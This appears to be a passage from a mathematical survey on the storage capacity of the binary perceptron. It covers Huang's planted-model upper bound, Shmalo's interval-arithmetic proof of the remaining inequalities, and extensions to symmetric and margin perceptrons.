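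Patterns from the planted model are still Gaussian, so we can predict AMP's behaviour on them much as in the original model. With probability tending to 1, AMP ends close to the planted pair. An ordinary pattern set with several TAP solutions in $R$ could have come from several planted models, one for each solution. But AMP ends at only one point, so it can find at most one of these solutions.

The average number of TAP solutions that AMP finds is at most 1. The solutions it misses contribute to the Kac–Rice integral only through planted pattern sets on which AMP fails. These sets are rare, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the determinant bound show that missed solutions make up a vanishing share of the average total. The average number of TAP solutions is therefore at most $1+o(1)$.

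The logarithm of $|\det\nabla^2\mathcal T|$ is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues' absolute values, so it could vary a lot if some eigenvalues were close to zero. In a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, such eigenvalues make the logarithm fluctuate by about $\sqrt{\ln N}$. In the planted model, the curvature used to prove existence also keeps the eigenvalues away from zero. A concentration theorem for random matrices then shows that the logarithm's fluctuations stay bounded as $N$ grows.

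Huang proved more than the capacity bound requires. Because the event we want to exclude is exponentially rare in the planted model, it would be enough to control the average number of TAP solutions and the determinant up to factors of $e^{o(N)}$.

All of these steps use a slightly modified version of $\mathcal T$. The original function is convex in $n$ but not strongly convex, and it behaves badly when some $m_i$ approaches ±1. Every solution of the original TAP equations also satisfies an extra identity, because $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i,\mu}n_\mu g_i^\mu m_i$ must have the same value whether it is calculated from the equations for $m$ or the equations for $n$. The solutions therefore lie on a surface with one dimension fewer than the full space, where the Kac–Rice formula in its standard form does not apply. Adding a little independent noise to the equations removes this constraint. The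 modification shrinks to zero at the end of the proof.

### Counting solutions in the planted model

The remaining step is to calculate the mean number of binary solutions in the planted model at load $\alpha^*$. Let $H$ and $h$ be normal variables with variances $\psi$ and $q$, and let $n=F(h)$.

Group the weight vectors by their *profile* $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda(H)$ is the average of $w_i$ over the weights whose $H_i$ is close to $H$. About $e^{N\,\mathbb E\,\eta(\Lambda(H))}$ weight vectors have a given profile. The probability that such a vector is a solution depends on the profile only through two numbers,

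$$a_1=\mathbb E[H\Lambda(H)],\qquad a_2=\mathbb E[\tanh(H)\,\Lambda(H)],$$

which are the vector's average products with the $H_i$ and the $m_i$. Inserting the formula for the planted patterns, its scaled sum with pattern $\mu$ is

$$\frac{a_2}{q}\,h_\mu+\frac{a_1}{\psi}\,n_\mu+\sqrt{1-\frac{a_2^2}{q}}\;u_\mu ,$$

where the $u_\mu$ are standard normal variables subject to $\sum_\mu n_\mu u_\mu=0$. Huang handled this restriction with the change of measure that Ding and Sun had used, which lowers the mean of each $u_\mu$ by $s\,n_\mu$. This costs a factor of $e^{Ns^2\psi/2}$ and gives a valid upper bound for every $s\ge0$, so we can choose the best one.

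There are infinitely many possible profiles, but only the one with the largest entropy matters for each pair $(a_1,a_2)$. A Lagrange multiplier calculation shows that it has the form

$$\Lambda(H)=\tanh(\lambda_1H+\lambda_2\tanh H).$$

This leaves two variables. The exponent of the mean number of solutions with this profile is at most

$$\mathcal S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\inf_{s\ge0}\left\{\frac{s^2\psi}{2}+\mathbb E\,\eta(\Lambda(H))+\alpha^*\,\mathbb E\ln\Psi\!\left(\frac{\kappa-\frac{a_2}{q}h-\frac{a_1}{\psi}n}{\sqrt{1-a_2^2/q}}+s\,n\right)\right\}.$$

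**Huang's two-variable condition** is that $\mathcal S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)\le0$ for all real $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

For example, $(0,0)$ describes weight vectors unrelated to both $m$ and $H$, so $a_1=a_2=0$ and the scaled sums are just the $u_\mu$. At zero margin these sums must all be non-negative, which is essentially impossible because $\sum_\mu n_\mu u_\mu=0$ and every $n_\mu$ is positive. The infimum over $s$ gives $\mathcal S(0,0)=-\infty$.

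### From the condition to the capacity

If the condition holds, the mean number of solutions in the planted model at load $\alpha^*$ is at most $e^{\delta N}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$ and large enough $N$. The rest of the proof is short:

1. Fix a small $\delta>0$. By Markov's inequality, the planted model has more than $e^{\delta N}$ solutions with exponentially small probability, since we can choose the bound on the mean to be $e^{\delta N/2}$.
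2. By the transfer inequality, the original model at load $\alpha^*$ has at most $e^{\delta N}$ solutions with high probability. The square root only halves the exponent.
3. Now raise the load to some $\alpha>\alpha^*$ by adding $(\alpha-\alpha^*)N$ new patterns. At zero margin, each one halves the mean number of remaining solutions. If $\delta$ is less than $(\alpha-\alpha^*)\ln 2$, this mean tends to zero, so almost every problem has no solution.

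With a million weights, raising the load from 0.8330786 to 0.834 adds 921 patterns and divides the mean number of solutions by $2^{921}$, or about $10^{277}$.

Huang's theorem applies to Gaussian patterns. The universality theorem of Nakajima and Sun extends the bound to ±1 patterns and to patterns with other independent entries that satisfy its conditions.

### The delicate point (1, 0)

At $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=(1,0)$ the profile is $\tanh H$, which is the profile of $m$ itself. These are the weight vectors that look like typical solutions. Gaussian integration by parts gives $a_2=q$ and $a_1=(1-q)\psi$, and the best $s$ is $\sqrt{1-q}$. The terms in $n$ then cancel, and the argument of $\Psi$ becomes $(\kappa-h)/\sqrt{1-q}$, as in the replica formula. At zero margin the three terms are

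$$0.5617+0.3437-0.9054=0 .$$

Their sum is the replica entropy $\mathcal G$, which is zero at the capacity by definition. So $\mathcal S$ equals zero, the largest value the condition allows, at the profile of typical solutions. If $\mathcal S$ were positive at any other profile, the mean count in the planted model could again be exponentially large, and the proof would fail.

A computer can show that $\mathcal S$ is negative at a point where it equals, say, −0.01, even if the calculation has a small error. But $\mathcal S$ is exactly zero at $(1,0)$, so any fixed error leaves the sign undecided at points close enough to it. The gradient of $\mathcal S$ also vanishes at $(1,0)$, so the proof has to use the second derivatives there.

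Huang simplified this by fixing $s=\sqrt{1-q}$ everywhere, which gives a function $\overline{\mathcal S}$ that lies on or above $\mathcal S$ and agrees with it at $(1,0)$. Its matrix of second derivatives at that point is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.0460&-0.0261\\-0.0261&-0.0208\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about −0.062 and −0.0044. Both are negative, so $(1,0)$ is a local maximum of $\overline{\mathcal S}$ and therefore of $\mathcal S$. But the second is very close to zero, because $H$ and $\tanh H$ have similar shapes and one can nearly compensate for the other. Lowering $\lambda_1$ by 0.053 and raising $\lambda_2$ by 0.085 reduces $\overline{\mathcal S}$ by only about 0.00002.

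For points further away, Huang had numerical evidence but no proof. He plotted $\overline{\mathcal S}$ against $\tanh\lambda_1$ and $\tanh\lambda_2$, which fits the whole plane into a square. In the plot, the function is never positive and appears to equal zero only at $(1,0)$.

### The other numerical conditions

Huang's theorem covers every margin $\kappa$ for which the two-variable condition and three simpler ones hold. At zero margin the simpler ones are:

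| Condition | Role in the proof | Result at zero margin |
|---|---|---|
| The replica equations have one solution near the capacity, and the entropy there crosses zero once | Defines $\alpha^*$, $q$ and $\psi$ | Proved by Ding and Sun |
| The left side of the de Almeida–Thouless condition is below 1 | Makes AMP converge | At most 0.5446 |
| An upper bound on the largest eigenvalue in the concavity proof is negative | Gives a unique TAP solution near the AMP output | At most −0.1906 |

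The eigenvalue bound has a free parameter, and it is enough to find one value that makes the bound negative. Huang used −0.669316.

In the first version of the proof, from 2024, Huang used ordinary computer calculations to evaluate the integrals for the last two rows and for the second derivatives at $(1,0)$. He replaced these with interval arithmetic in the April 2025 revision. The calculations use the ranges of $\alpha^*$, $q$ and $\psi$ from Ding and Sun. Both versions assume the two-variable condition.

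## Verifying the remaining inequalities by computer

In 2024 the proof of the capacity still depended on two unproved inequalities. Ding and Sun needed $\mathcal S(\lambda)<0$ for every $\lambda$ except 0 and 1, to control pairs of solutions. Huang needed $\mathcal S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)\le0$ on the whole plane, to control the mean number of solutions in the planted model. Both functions are explicit, but they contain integrals with no closed form, and the evidence for their signs came from ordinary floating-point computation. In a version of the online table *Ising perceptron capacity threshold* from before July 2026, the best unconditional upper bound is 0.847, and the only unconditional lower bound is that the capacity is positive.

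Shmalo proved both inequalities in July 2026 with interval arithmetic.

### Why a plot is not a proof

A plot shows a function at finitely many points, and the function could be positive between them. Ordinary numerical integration adds another uncertainty, because the software only estimates the error. If the integrand has a narrow spike between the sample points, both the result and the error estimate can be wrong.

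Ding and Sun had already dealt with the gaps between points in 2018. They cut the range of $\lambda$ into short intervals and used the worst value of each parameter on each interval, so one negative number covered the whole interval. But they calculated the integrals with a non-rigorous package, which they said they intended to replace with a rigorous method. Huang had only plots for the two-variable condition.

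Interval arithmetic handles both problems. The computer stores each quantity as a range that is certain to contain the true value, and it rounds the ends outward after every operation. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, then $x^2$ lies between 0.25 and 0.36 and $x^2-x$ lies between −0.35 and −0.14, so $x^2-x$ is negative for every $x$ in the range. To find a range for an integral, the program finds a range for the integrand on each of many short intervals and adds a proven bound for the tails. Shmalo used Arb, a software library for ball arithmetic, which is interval arithmetic with each range stored as a midpoint and a radius.

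The ranges can become much too wide. In the example, $x^2-x$ varies only between −0.25 and −0.24, but the arithmetic treats $x^2$ and $x$ as if they could vary independently. Shorter intervals help, and so does using the slope. At the midpoint, $x^2-x$ is −0.2475. Its slope is between 0 and 0.2, so it changes by at most 0.01 from there, which gives the range −0.2575 to −0.2375.

### The digits of α*

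Both inequalities involve $\alpha^*$, $q$ and $\psi$, which we know only approximately. Shmalo therefore began by re-proving Ding and Sun's ranges for them, which took 13 interval checks. The result is

$$0.833078599\le\alpha^*\le0.833078600,$$

together with narrow ranges for $q$, near 0.56395, and $\psi$, near 2.57635. A change of one billionth in $\alpha^*$ moves $q$ by about 0.8 billionths and $\psi$ by about 12 billionths.

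The replica entropy is only about a billionth from zero at the two ends of the range for $\alpha^*$, so the integrals have to be more accurate than that. All the later checks use the full ranges, so they hold wherever in those ranges the true values lie.

### The one-variable condition

Shmalo followed Ding and Sun's division of the possible values of $\lambda$, which run from about −0.42 to 1. At $\lambda=0$ the function and its slope are both zero, so the program has to check different things in different places:

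| Range of λ | What the program proves |
|---|---|
| −0.42 to −0.125 | The function is negative |
| −0.125 to −0.03 | The slope is positive |
| −0.03 to 0.05 | The second derivative is negative |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | The slope is negative |
| 0.2 to 0.982 | The function is negative |
| 0.982 to 1 | An explicit estimate is negative |

The function therefore decreases from zero on both sides of $\lambda=0$ until it is low enough to check directly. For simplicity, the slope and curvature checks use an upper bound on $\mathcal S$ that omits the correction $\mathcal A$, which is never positive.

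The check was most delicate for $\lambda$ between −0.125 and −0.03. The slope there is only about 0.002 above the value where the check would fail, and direct ball arithmetic gave ranges about a hundred times wider than the pieces of $\lambda$. Shmalo used the midpoint method on this interval, dividing it into 578 pieces.

### The constants that failed

The proof near $\lambda=1$ in Ding and Sun's 2018 preprint contained wrong constants. As $\iota=1-\lambda$ grows from zero, the number of pairs increases, which raises the exponent by at most about $0.81\,\iota+\frac{\iota}{2}\ln\frac1\iota$, and the probability that both vectors satisfy all patterns decreases, which changes the exponent by at most $0.285\,\iota-0.45\sqrt\iota$. In the preprint, Ding and Sun conclude that the total is negative from $\lambda=0.98$ upward.

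The 0.81 came from a bound on $\iota$ in terms of an auxiliary parameter $A$, which goes to infinity as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The preprint gives

$$\iota\le\frac{1.78}{A}+\frac{4.3}{A^2}.$$

The first constant should be $\frac{2}{1-q}\,\mathbb E[\operatorname{sech}(\sqrt\psi\,z)]\approx2.678$. At $A=100$ the printed bound gives 0.0182, but the true $\iota$ is about 0.0263. A reader could have caught this error without interval arithmetic, because the next step of the preprint uses $\iota>0.025$ at $A=100$.

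Shmalo replaced 1.78 with 2.678 and 4.3 with 3.162. The 4.3 was a valid bound but looser than necessary. The 0.45 was slightly too large, and interval evaluation supports only 0.4447.

With the corrected constants, 0.81 becomes about 1.00, and the estimate divided by $\sqrt\iota$ is about +0.014 at $\lambda=0.98$, so the original argument fails there, although the inequality itself is true. At $\lambda=0.982$ the estimate divided by $\sqrt\iota$ is about −0.003, and it stays negative from there to 1. Shmalo's estimate therefore starts at 0.982, and the direct check of the function covers the values below it.

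### From the plane to a bounded region

Huang's condition covers every pair $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$, so a finite grid can't cover the whole plane in these coordinates. Shmalo instead used two averages of the profile $\Lambda$ from Huang's proof as coordinates, $a_1=\mathbb E[H\Lambda(H)]$ and $a_2=\mathbb E[\tanh(H)\Lambda(H)]$. These averages determine the probability part of $\mathcal S$. Since $\Lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, $|a_1|$ is at most $\mathbb E|H|\approx1.28$ and $|a_2|$ is at most $\mathbb E|\tanh H|\approx0.69$. The possible pairs $(a_1,a_2)$ therefore form a bounded set $K$, which is convex because averaging two profiles also averages their pairs. The whole $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ plane maps into $K$, with distant points landing near the edge.

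The next problem is to bound the entropy of the profiles. A ±1 variable with mean $x$ has entropy $\eta(x)$, and for any number $\beta$

$$\eta(x)+\beta x\le\ln(2\cosh\beta).$$

Setting $\beta=b_1H+b_2\tanh H$ and averaging over $H$ gives, for any profile with averages $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\mathbb E\,\eta(\Lambda(H))\;\le\;\mathbb E\ln\big(2\cosh(b_1H+b_2\tanh H)\big)-b_1a_1-b_2a_2 .$$

The right side is linear in $a_1$ and $a_2$, and it is an upper bound for every choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$, with equality at the best choice. The probability part is an infimum over $s$, so any fixed $s$ also gives an upper bound for it.

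For example, at $a_1=a_2=0$ we can take $b_1=b_2=0$ and $s=1$. The entropy bound is then $\ln2\approx0.693$, the shift adds $\psi/2\approx1.288$, and the probability term is about −2.507. The total is about −0.53, so the inequality holds there by a wide margin.

The program divides $K$ into small cells and repeats this on each one:

1. Choose $b_1$, $b_2$ and $s$ with ordinary floating-point arithmetic.
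2. Use Arb to enclose the total bound over the whole cell.
3. If the upper end of the enclosure is negative, accept the cell. Otherwise, split it and try again.

A bad choice in step 1 can make the check fail but can't make a false inequality pass. Cells that lie entirely outside $K$ need no check. The best $b$ goes to infinity at the edge of $K$, so for cells that cross the edge the program uses a finite $b$, which still gives a valid bound. Shmalo's program accepted 3,321 cells in this way.

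### The point where the function is zero

Such a check cannot succeed at $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=(1,0)$, the profile of typical solutions, because $\mathcal S$ is exactly zero there. In the new coordinates, this point is $a^*=(\psi(1-q),\,q)\approx(1.123,\,0.564)$.

Shmalo treated the neighbourhood of $a^*$ one ray at a time. Let $f(t)$ be the upper bound at distance $t$ from $a^*$ in a fixed direction. Huang's formulas give $f(0)=f'(0)=0$ exactly, so the computer only has to check that $f''(t)\le0$ along the ray, which makes $f$ concave and therefore never positive.

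Even this is difficult, because $H$ and $\tanh H$ are strongly correlated. A small box around $a^*$ corresponds to a region of the $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ plane stretched by a factor of about 220 in one direction, and the entropy's second derivatives vary too much over that region for direct interval evaluation to work.

The entropy's second derivative in direction $v$ is $-v^\top Q^{-1}v$, where

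$$Q=\mathbb E\big[ff^\top\operatorname{sech}^2(\lambda_1H+\lambda_2\tanh H)\big],\qquad f=(H,\tanh H).$$

If a matrix $B$ is at least as large as $Q$ throughout the region (meaning that $B-Q$ has no negative eigenvalues), then the second derivative is at most $-v^\top B^{-1}v$, so it is enough to prove that the rest of $f''(t)$ is at most $v^\top B^{-1}v$. For most directions, Shmalo could use the simple matrix $B=\mathbb E[ff^\top]$, which works for the whole plane. In the narrow range of stretched directions, the program first proves that $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)$ stays inside a small rectangle and then calculates a sharper $B$ for that rectangle.

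The variable $s$ must also change smoothly along a ray, or the pieces would not join into one concave function. Shmalo made it change linearly, using the same rule for all rays and pieces.

This argument covers a star-shaped region around $a^*$, with a radius of 0.005 in most directions and up to 0.012 in the stretched ones. It used 16,543 pieces of rays. The grid calculation skipped only cells already proven to lie entirely inside this region, so the two parts leave no gap.

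### Errors that interval arithmetic cannot catch

Arb guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the program contains the right formula. Shmalo reports two formula errors, both corrected before the final runs.

One mistake was in the integration rule. On a short piece with midpoint $m$, a function $g(z)$ equals $g(m)$ plus a slope times $z-m$. An early version multiplied the range of slopes by the integral of $z-m$, which is almost zero, so the error range almost vanished. This is wrong because the slope also changes across the piece. For $g(z)=z^2$ between −1 and 1, the faulty rule gives an integral of exactly 0, while the true value is 2/3. Shmalo found this mistake when a separate 30-digit calculation gave a value outside the supposedly guaranteed range. The other mistake was a wrong sign in a second derivative, found by comparing it with finite differences.

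Two AI systems, Fable 5 from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, did most of the work during long unattended sessions. Fable 5 developed the main mathematical structure and wrote most of the code and the first draft. Codex audited and repaired the programs. Shmalo set the goal, supervised the runs and reviewed the mathematics.

### The complete theorem

Let the entries of the patterns be independent draws from one fixed subgaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the Gaussian or the ±1 distribution. At zero margin, the largest number $M_N$ of patterns that $N$ binary weights can store then satisfies

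$$\frac{M_N}{N}\to\alpha^*\quad\text{in probability},\qquad \alpha^*\in[0.833078599,\;0.833078600],$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the load at which the replica entropy $\mathcal G$ reaches zero. The proof combines five results:

| Result | Proved by |
|---|---|
| Below $\alpha^*$, solutions exist with probability bounded away from zero, for Gaussian patterns and under the one-variable condition | Ding and Sun |
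| That probability rises to nearly 1 at every lower load | Nakajima and Sun, extending Xu's theorem for ±1 patterns |
| Above $\alpha^*$, almost no problem has a solution, for Gaussian patterns and under the two-variable condition | Huang |
| Both conditions hold, and $\alpha^*$ lies in the stated range | Shmalo |
| The capacity is the same for the other pattern distributions | Nakajima and Sun |

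The theorem covers only zero margin, because the numerical conditions would need new checks at any other margin. It also gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely a solution is with 1,000 weights at load 0.82.

### Checking the proof

Shmalo published the programs, the certificates and the raw records with the paper. The final verification program for the neighbourhood of $a^*$ recalculates every bound and checks that the result matches the published file byte for byte. Rerunning it requires the specified versions of Python and of python-flint, the package that provides Arb.

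Writing a separate program from the definitions and comparing a few values is more informative than rerunning the same code, which would not have exposed either of the two formula mistakes. For instance, the gradient of $\mathbb E\ln(2\cosh(b_1H+b_2\tanh H))$ at $b=(1,0)$ must be $a^*$, or about (1.1234, 0.5639). This calculation revealed the faulty integration rule. A reader also has to check the arguments that Shmalo proved on paper to connect the programs to the theorem, such as the linear entropy bound and the ray argument.

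*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) treats the zero-margin capacity as established, citing the proofs by Ding and Sun, Huang, and Shmalo. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent reimplementation of the calculations or a version of the whole proof in a proof assistant such as Lean.

Nakajima's proof that the replica equations have only one solution uses no computer, so part of the computation already has an alternative. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) rederive the replica formula by another route in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, but this does not check the capacity. Their calculation starts from scoring functions that are positive mixtures of exponentials, which give every weight vector a positive score on every pattern. They substitute the step function at the end to get the formula for the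 binary perceptron, but the step function is not such a mixture because it is zero for every pattern that the weights fail to store.

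## Applying the methods to other binary classifiers

A unit may differ from the standard binary perceptron by demanding a margin, accepting only a band of sums, or using weights other than ±1. Take any rule that accepts or rejects a pattern according to its scaled sum $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_ig_i$, and let $P$ be the probability that the rule accepts a standard normal variable $Z$. These steps give a first answer for ±1 weights:

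1. Calculate the counting bound, $\ln2/(-\ln P)$. The capacity cannot exceed it, whatever the rule.
2. Ask whether reversing the sign of every weight always turns a solution into another solution. If it does, the solutions have no common lean, and the plain first and second moments may be enough.
3. In that case, check that the exponent for the number of pairs of solutions has its maximum at overlap zero for every load below the counting bound. If so, the capacity equals the counting bound.
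4. If step 2 or step 3 fails, calculate the replica entropy, find the load at which it reaches zero, and check that the replica solution is stable there. The result is a prediction. Proving it will probably require conditioning on AMP or planting a TAP solution.

Reversal symmetry is easy to check, but the weaker condition $m=0$ is enough for step 2, where $m$ is the average of $Z$ with rejected values counted as zero. For two weight vectors with a small overlap $\rho$, the rule accepts both sums with probability about $P^2+m^2\rho$. The plain second moment method fails at zero margin because $m$ is not zero there. Reversal symmetry implies $m=0$, but some rules without this symmetry also have $m=0$.

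For example, the reversed-wedge perceptron accepts sums above $\gamma$ and sums between $-\gamma$ and 0. Here $m=2\varphi(\gamma)-\varphi(0)$, which vanishes at $\gamma=\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$. The rule accepts half of all sums, so the counting bound is 1. At this $\gamma$ the replica equations have a solution with $q=\psi=0$, and its entropy reaches zero at load 1. Aubin and colleagues list the reversed wedge among the models in which replica calculations had already reproduced the counting bound.

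### The symmetric binary perceptron

The symmetric binary perceptron accepts scaled sums between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. Its capacity is

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln\mathbb P(|Z|\le\kappa)} .$$

At $\kappa=1$, a given weight vector satisfies a pattern with probability 0.683, and the capacity is 1.816. The capacity is 0.72 at $\kappa=0.5$ and 14.9 at $\kappa=2$. The capacity formula is proved for every positive $\kappa$.

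The upper bound is the usual counting argument. For the lower bound, let $s$ be the average of $Z^2$ over the accepted values. For two weight vectors with overlap $\rho$, the probability that a pattern accepts both is

$$p(\rho)=P^2\left(1+\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}\rho^2+\dots\right),$$

with no term in $\rho$. The number of pairs with overlap $\rho$ contributes $-\rho^2/2$ to the exponent. The exponent for pairs of solutions therefore has a local maximum at $\rho=0$ as long as

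$$\theta=\alpha(1-s)^2<1 .$$

At $\kappa=1$, $s$ is 0.291, and $\theta$ is still only 0.91 at the capacity.

The other possible maximum is at $\rho=\pm1$, where the two solutions are identical or opposite. The average number of such pairs is proportional to the average number of solutions, $\mathbb E[Z]$, while all other pairs contribute about $\mathbb E[Z]^2$. These pairs are therefore negligible exactly when $\mathbb E[Z]$ is large, which holds at every load below the counting bound. So the first and second moments give the same threshold.

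Aubin and colleagues carried out this argument in 2019, assuming from numerical plots that the exponent has no other maximum in between. They concluded that solutions exist below $\alpha_c$ with probability bounded away from zero. For Gaussian patterns, the ratio $\mathbb E[Z^2]/\mathbb E[Z]^2$ tends to $1/\sqrt{1-\theta}$. At $\kappa=1$ and load 1.5 the limit is 2.0, so the argument guarantees only that a solution exists with probability at least about one half.

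Two papers from February 2021 showed that this probability is nearly 1. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) added the patterns one at a time and showed by induction that the logarithm of the number of solutions stays within order $\ln N$ of the logarithm of the average number. Their proof still relies on the assumption about the exponent. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) also proved that assumption, so their theorem is unconditional.

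### How much the number of solutions varies

Abbe and colleagues also found the limiting distribution of the number of solutions. At any load below the capacity, $Z/\mathbb E[Z]$ converges to a lognormal variable, one whose logarithm is normally distributed. For ±1 patterns, the logarithm has variance

$$\sigma^2=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\theta)-\tfrac{\theta}{2}$$

and mean $-\sigma^2/2$. For Gaussian patterns the last term of the variance is absent. Sah and Sawhney, in *Distribution of the Threshold for the Symmetric Perceptron*, trace the difference to the squares of the pattern entries, which vary for Gaussian patterns but always equal 1 for ±1 patterns.

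In the symmetric binary perceptron with 1,000 weights, $\kappa=1$ and load 1.5, the average number of solutions is about $10^{52}$. For Gaussian patterns, the median is about 0.70 times the average. In the ordinary perceptron at load 0.833, the average exceeds the typical number by a factor of about $10^{50}$.

The remaining variation comes from weak correlations between weights. A pattern that forces the sum to be small makes it slightly less likely that two terms $w_ig_i$ and $w_jg_j$ have the same sign. Together, the patterns give each pair of weights a random preference, of order $1/\sqrt N$, for agreeing or disagreeing. These preferences can be compatible or conflict around a closed chain of weights. Abbe and colleagues defined a weighted sum $Y$ over such chains, up to length $\ln N$, and proved that $Z/(\mathbb E[Z]\,e^{Y})$ tends to 1. The chains therefore account for all the variation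 that had kept the second moment bound on the probability below 1.

This control also means that if a single weight vector is planted as a solution, any event whose probability tends to zero in the planted model also has probability tending to zero in the original one. Abbe and colleagues used this property to prove that typical solutions are isolated. The ordinary perceptron does not have this property.

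*Free energy fluctuations of symmetric perceptron models up to and including criticality* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the lognormal law to a broad class of rules that treat a sum and its negative alike. For Gaussian patterns, the variance is $-\frac12\ln(1-\theta)$ if the exponent for pairs has its only maximum at overlap zero. The rule affects this variance only through $s$. At $\theta=1$ the formula diverges, and the variance instead grows like $\frac16\ln N$, about 1.2 for 1,000 weights and 2.3 for a million.

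### How sharp the transition is

In the symmetric model, adding a fixed number of patterns takes the problem from almost certainly solvable to almost certainly unsolvable, however large $N$ is. Altschuler (2022), in *Critical Window of The Symmetric Perceptron*, first proved that the transition spans at most order $\ln N$ patterns. He also used the second moment method to show that a solution exists with positive probability at exactly $\alpha_cN$ patterns, where the average number of solutions is 1.

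Sah and Sawhney then found the limiting distribution. With $\alpha_cN+k$ Gaussian patterns, the probability that no solution exists is approximately

$$\mathbb E\left[\exp\left(-\tfrac12\,e^{Y^*}P^k\right)\right],$$

where $Y^*$ is normal with variance $-\frac12\ln(1-\theta)$ and mean minus half of that, evaluated at the capacity. The error is at most a negative power of $N$.

In the formula, $P^k$ is the average number of solutions with $\alpha_cN+k$ patterns, and $e^{Y^*}$ is the lognormal factor for the particular pattern set. The factor ½ appears because solutions come in pairs $w$ and $-w$. Shortly before the capacity, the number of remaining solutions is only a small power of $N$, and any two from different pairs are nearly orthogonal. New patterns therefore eliminate the pairs almost independently, and the number of surviving pairs is close to a Poisson variable with mean $\frac12e^{Y^*}P^k$.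 The exponential is the probability that this variable is zero.

At $\kappa=1$ the formula gives:

| Patterns, relative to $\alpha_cN$ | Probability that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| 10 fewer | 0.98 |
| 5 fewer | 0.76 |
| Equal | 0.31 |
| 5 more | 0.07 |

These probabilities are the same for a thousand weights as for a million, up to the error term. Well above the capacity, each additional pattern multiplies the probability of a solution by about $P$.

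For the ordinary perceptron, Altschuler cites a conjecture of Ding and Sun that the transition spans order $\sqrt N$ patterns, or roughly 30 for 1,000 weights. Ding and Sun expect the mean of the solutions to fluctuate from one pattern set to the next, and the capacity to fluctuate with it. In the symmetric model that mean is always zero. Xu's theorem gives a much larger upper bound on the width for the ordinary perceptron, only slightly smaller than $N$.

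Combinatorialists study the same problem under the name *discrepancy*. They fix the number of patterns and look for the smallest $\kappa$ at which a solution exists. Altschuler showed that this smallest $\kappa$ and the capacity have fluctuations of the same order, so a result about the fluctuations of one gives a result about those of the other.

### Demanding large sums instead of small ones

Aubin and colleagues also studied the opposite rule, which accepts a scaled sum only if its absolute value is at least $\kappa$. Reversing the weights still preserves solutions, so step 2 of the procedure succeeds, but step 3 can fail.

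The accepted sums are larger than usual, so $s$ is above 1. At $\kappa=1$, $s$ is 2.53, and $\theta=\alpha(s-1)^2$ reaches 1 at load 0.430, below the counting bound of 0.604. Between these loads, overlap zero is a local minimum of the exponent, and pairs with a non-zero overlap dominate the second moment. This happens because weight vectors along the directions in which the patterns vary most have larger sums, so solutions concentrate near those directions.

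Counting works only for $\kappa$ below about 0.817. In this range the capacity is $\ln2/(-\ln\mathbb P(|Z|\ge\kappa))$, which is 1.44 at $\kappa=0.5$. The proof assumes that the exponent has no unexpected maximum. Perkins and Xu extended their sharp threshold to this range under the same assumption.

For $\kappa$ above 0.817, the capacity has only been predicted. At $\kappa=1.5$ the counting bound is 0.344. Aubin and colleagues obtained 0.334 from the replica-symmetric formula and 0.337 from one step of symmetry breaking. These labels are probably swapped, because Aubin and colleagues also report that the one-step entropy is lower, which would make the one-step capacity lower too. Neither value can be exact. The one-step formula gives every pair of solutions a positive overlap, but $-w$ is a solution whenever $w$ is, so the smallest overlap in a correct formula has to be 0. They expect the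 exact answer to need infinitely many steps.

Du and colleagues credit two OpenAI manuscripts from 2026 with proving a formula for the limiting entropy for general rules, including those with infinitely many steps. *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (2026) also derives a general formula, for both binary and real weights. Its pattern term comes from solving a partial differential equation, so finding the load where the entropy vanishes requires more than the one-dimensional averages used for the ordinary perceptron.

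### The ordinary perceptron with a margin

With a margin $\kappa$, every scaled sum must be at least $\kappa$. Reversing the weights does not preserve solutions, so step 4 applies, and the predicted capacity is the zero of the replica entropy $\mathcal G$ at that $\kappa$. Aubin and colleagues checked that the replica-symmetric solution is stable at the predicted capacity for all margins, including negative ones. In the spherical perceptron, by contrast, replica symmetry breaks at every negative margin.

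At $\kappa=1$, solving the two stationarity equations and setting the entropy to zero gives a capacity of about 0.271, with an overlap of about 0.70. The proved upper bounds for this margin are 0.377 from counting and 0.331 from Stojnic's comparison argument. With 1,000 weights, raising the margin from 0 to 1 reduces the predicted number of patterns from 833 to about 271.

| Margin | Capacity | Status |
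|---|---|---|
| Very negative | close to $\ln2/\Phi(\kappa)$ | Proved |
| −1.508 | 10 | Predicted, supported by exhaustive search |
| 0 | 0.8331 | Proved |
| 1 | 0.271 | Predicted |
| Very large | close to $2/(\pi\kappa^2)$ | Proved |

Here $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\kappa$.

For margins between these extremes, the proofs are conditional. Huang's upper bound and most of Ding and Sun's lower bound carry over, and Nakajima's uniqueness proof covers every $\kappa\ge0$. Proving the capacity at $\kappa=0.5$, for example, would still require certifying the remaining inequalities there, as Shmalo did at $\kappa=0$. At small enough loads, Bolthausen and colleagues' theorem gives the entropy at any margin without such checks.

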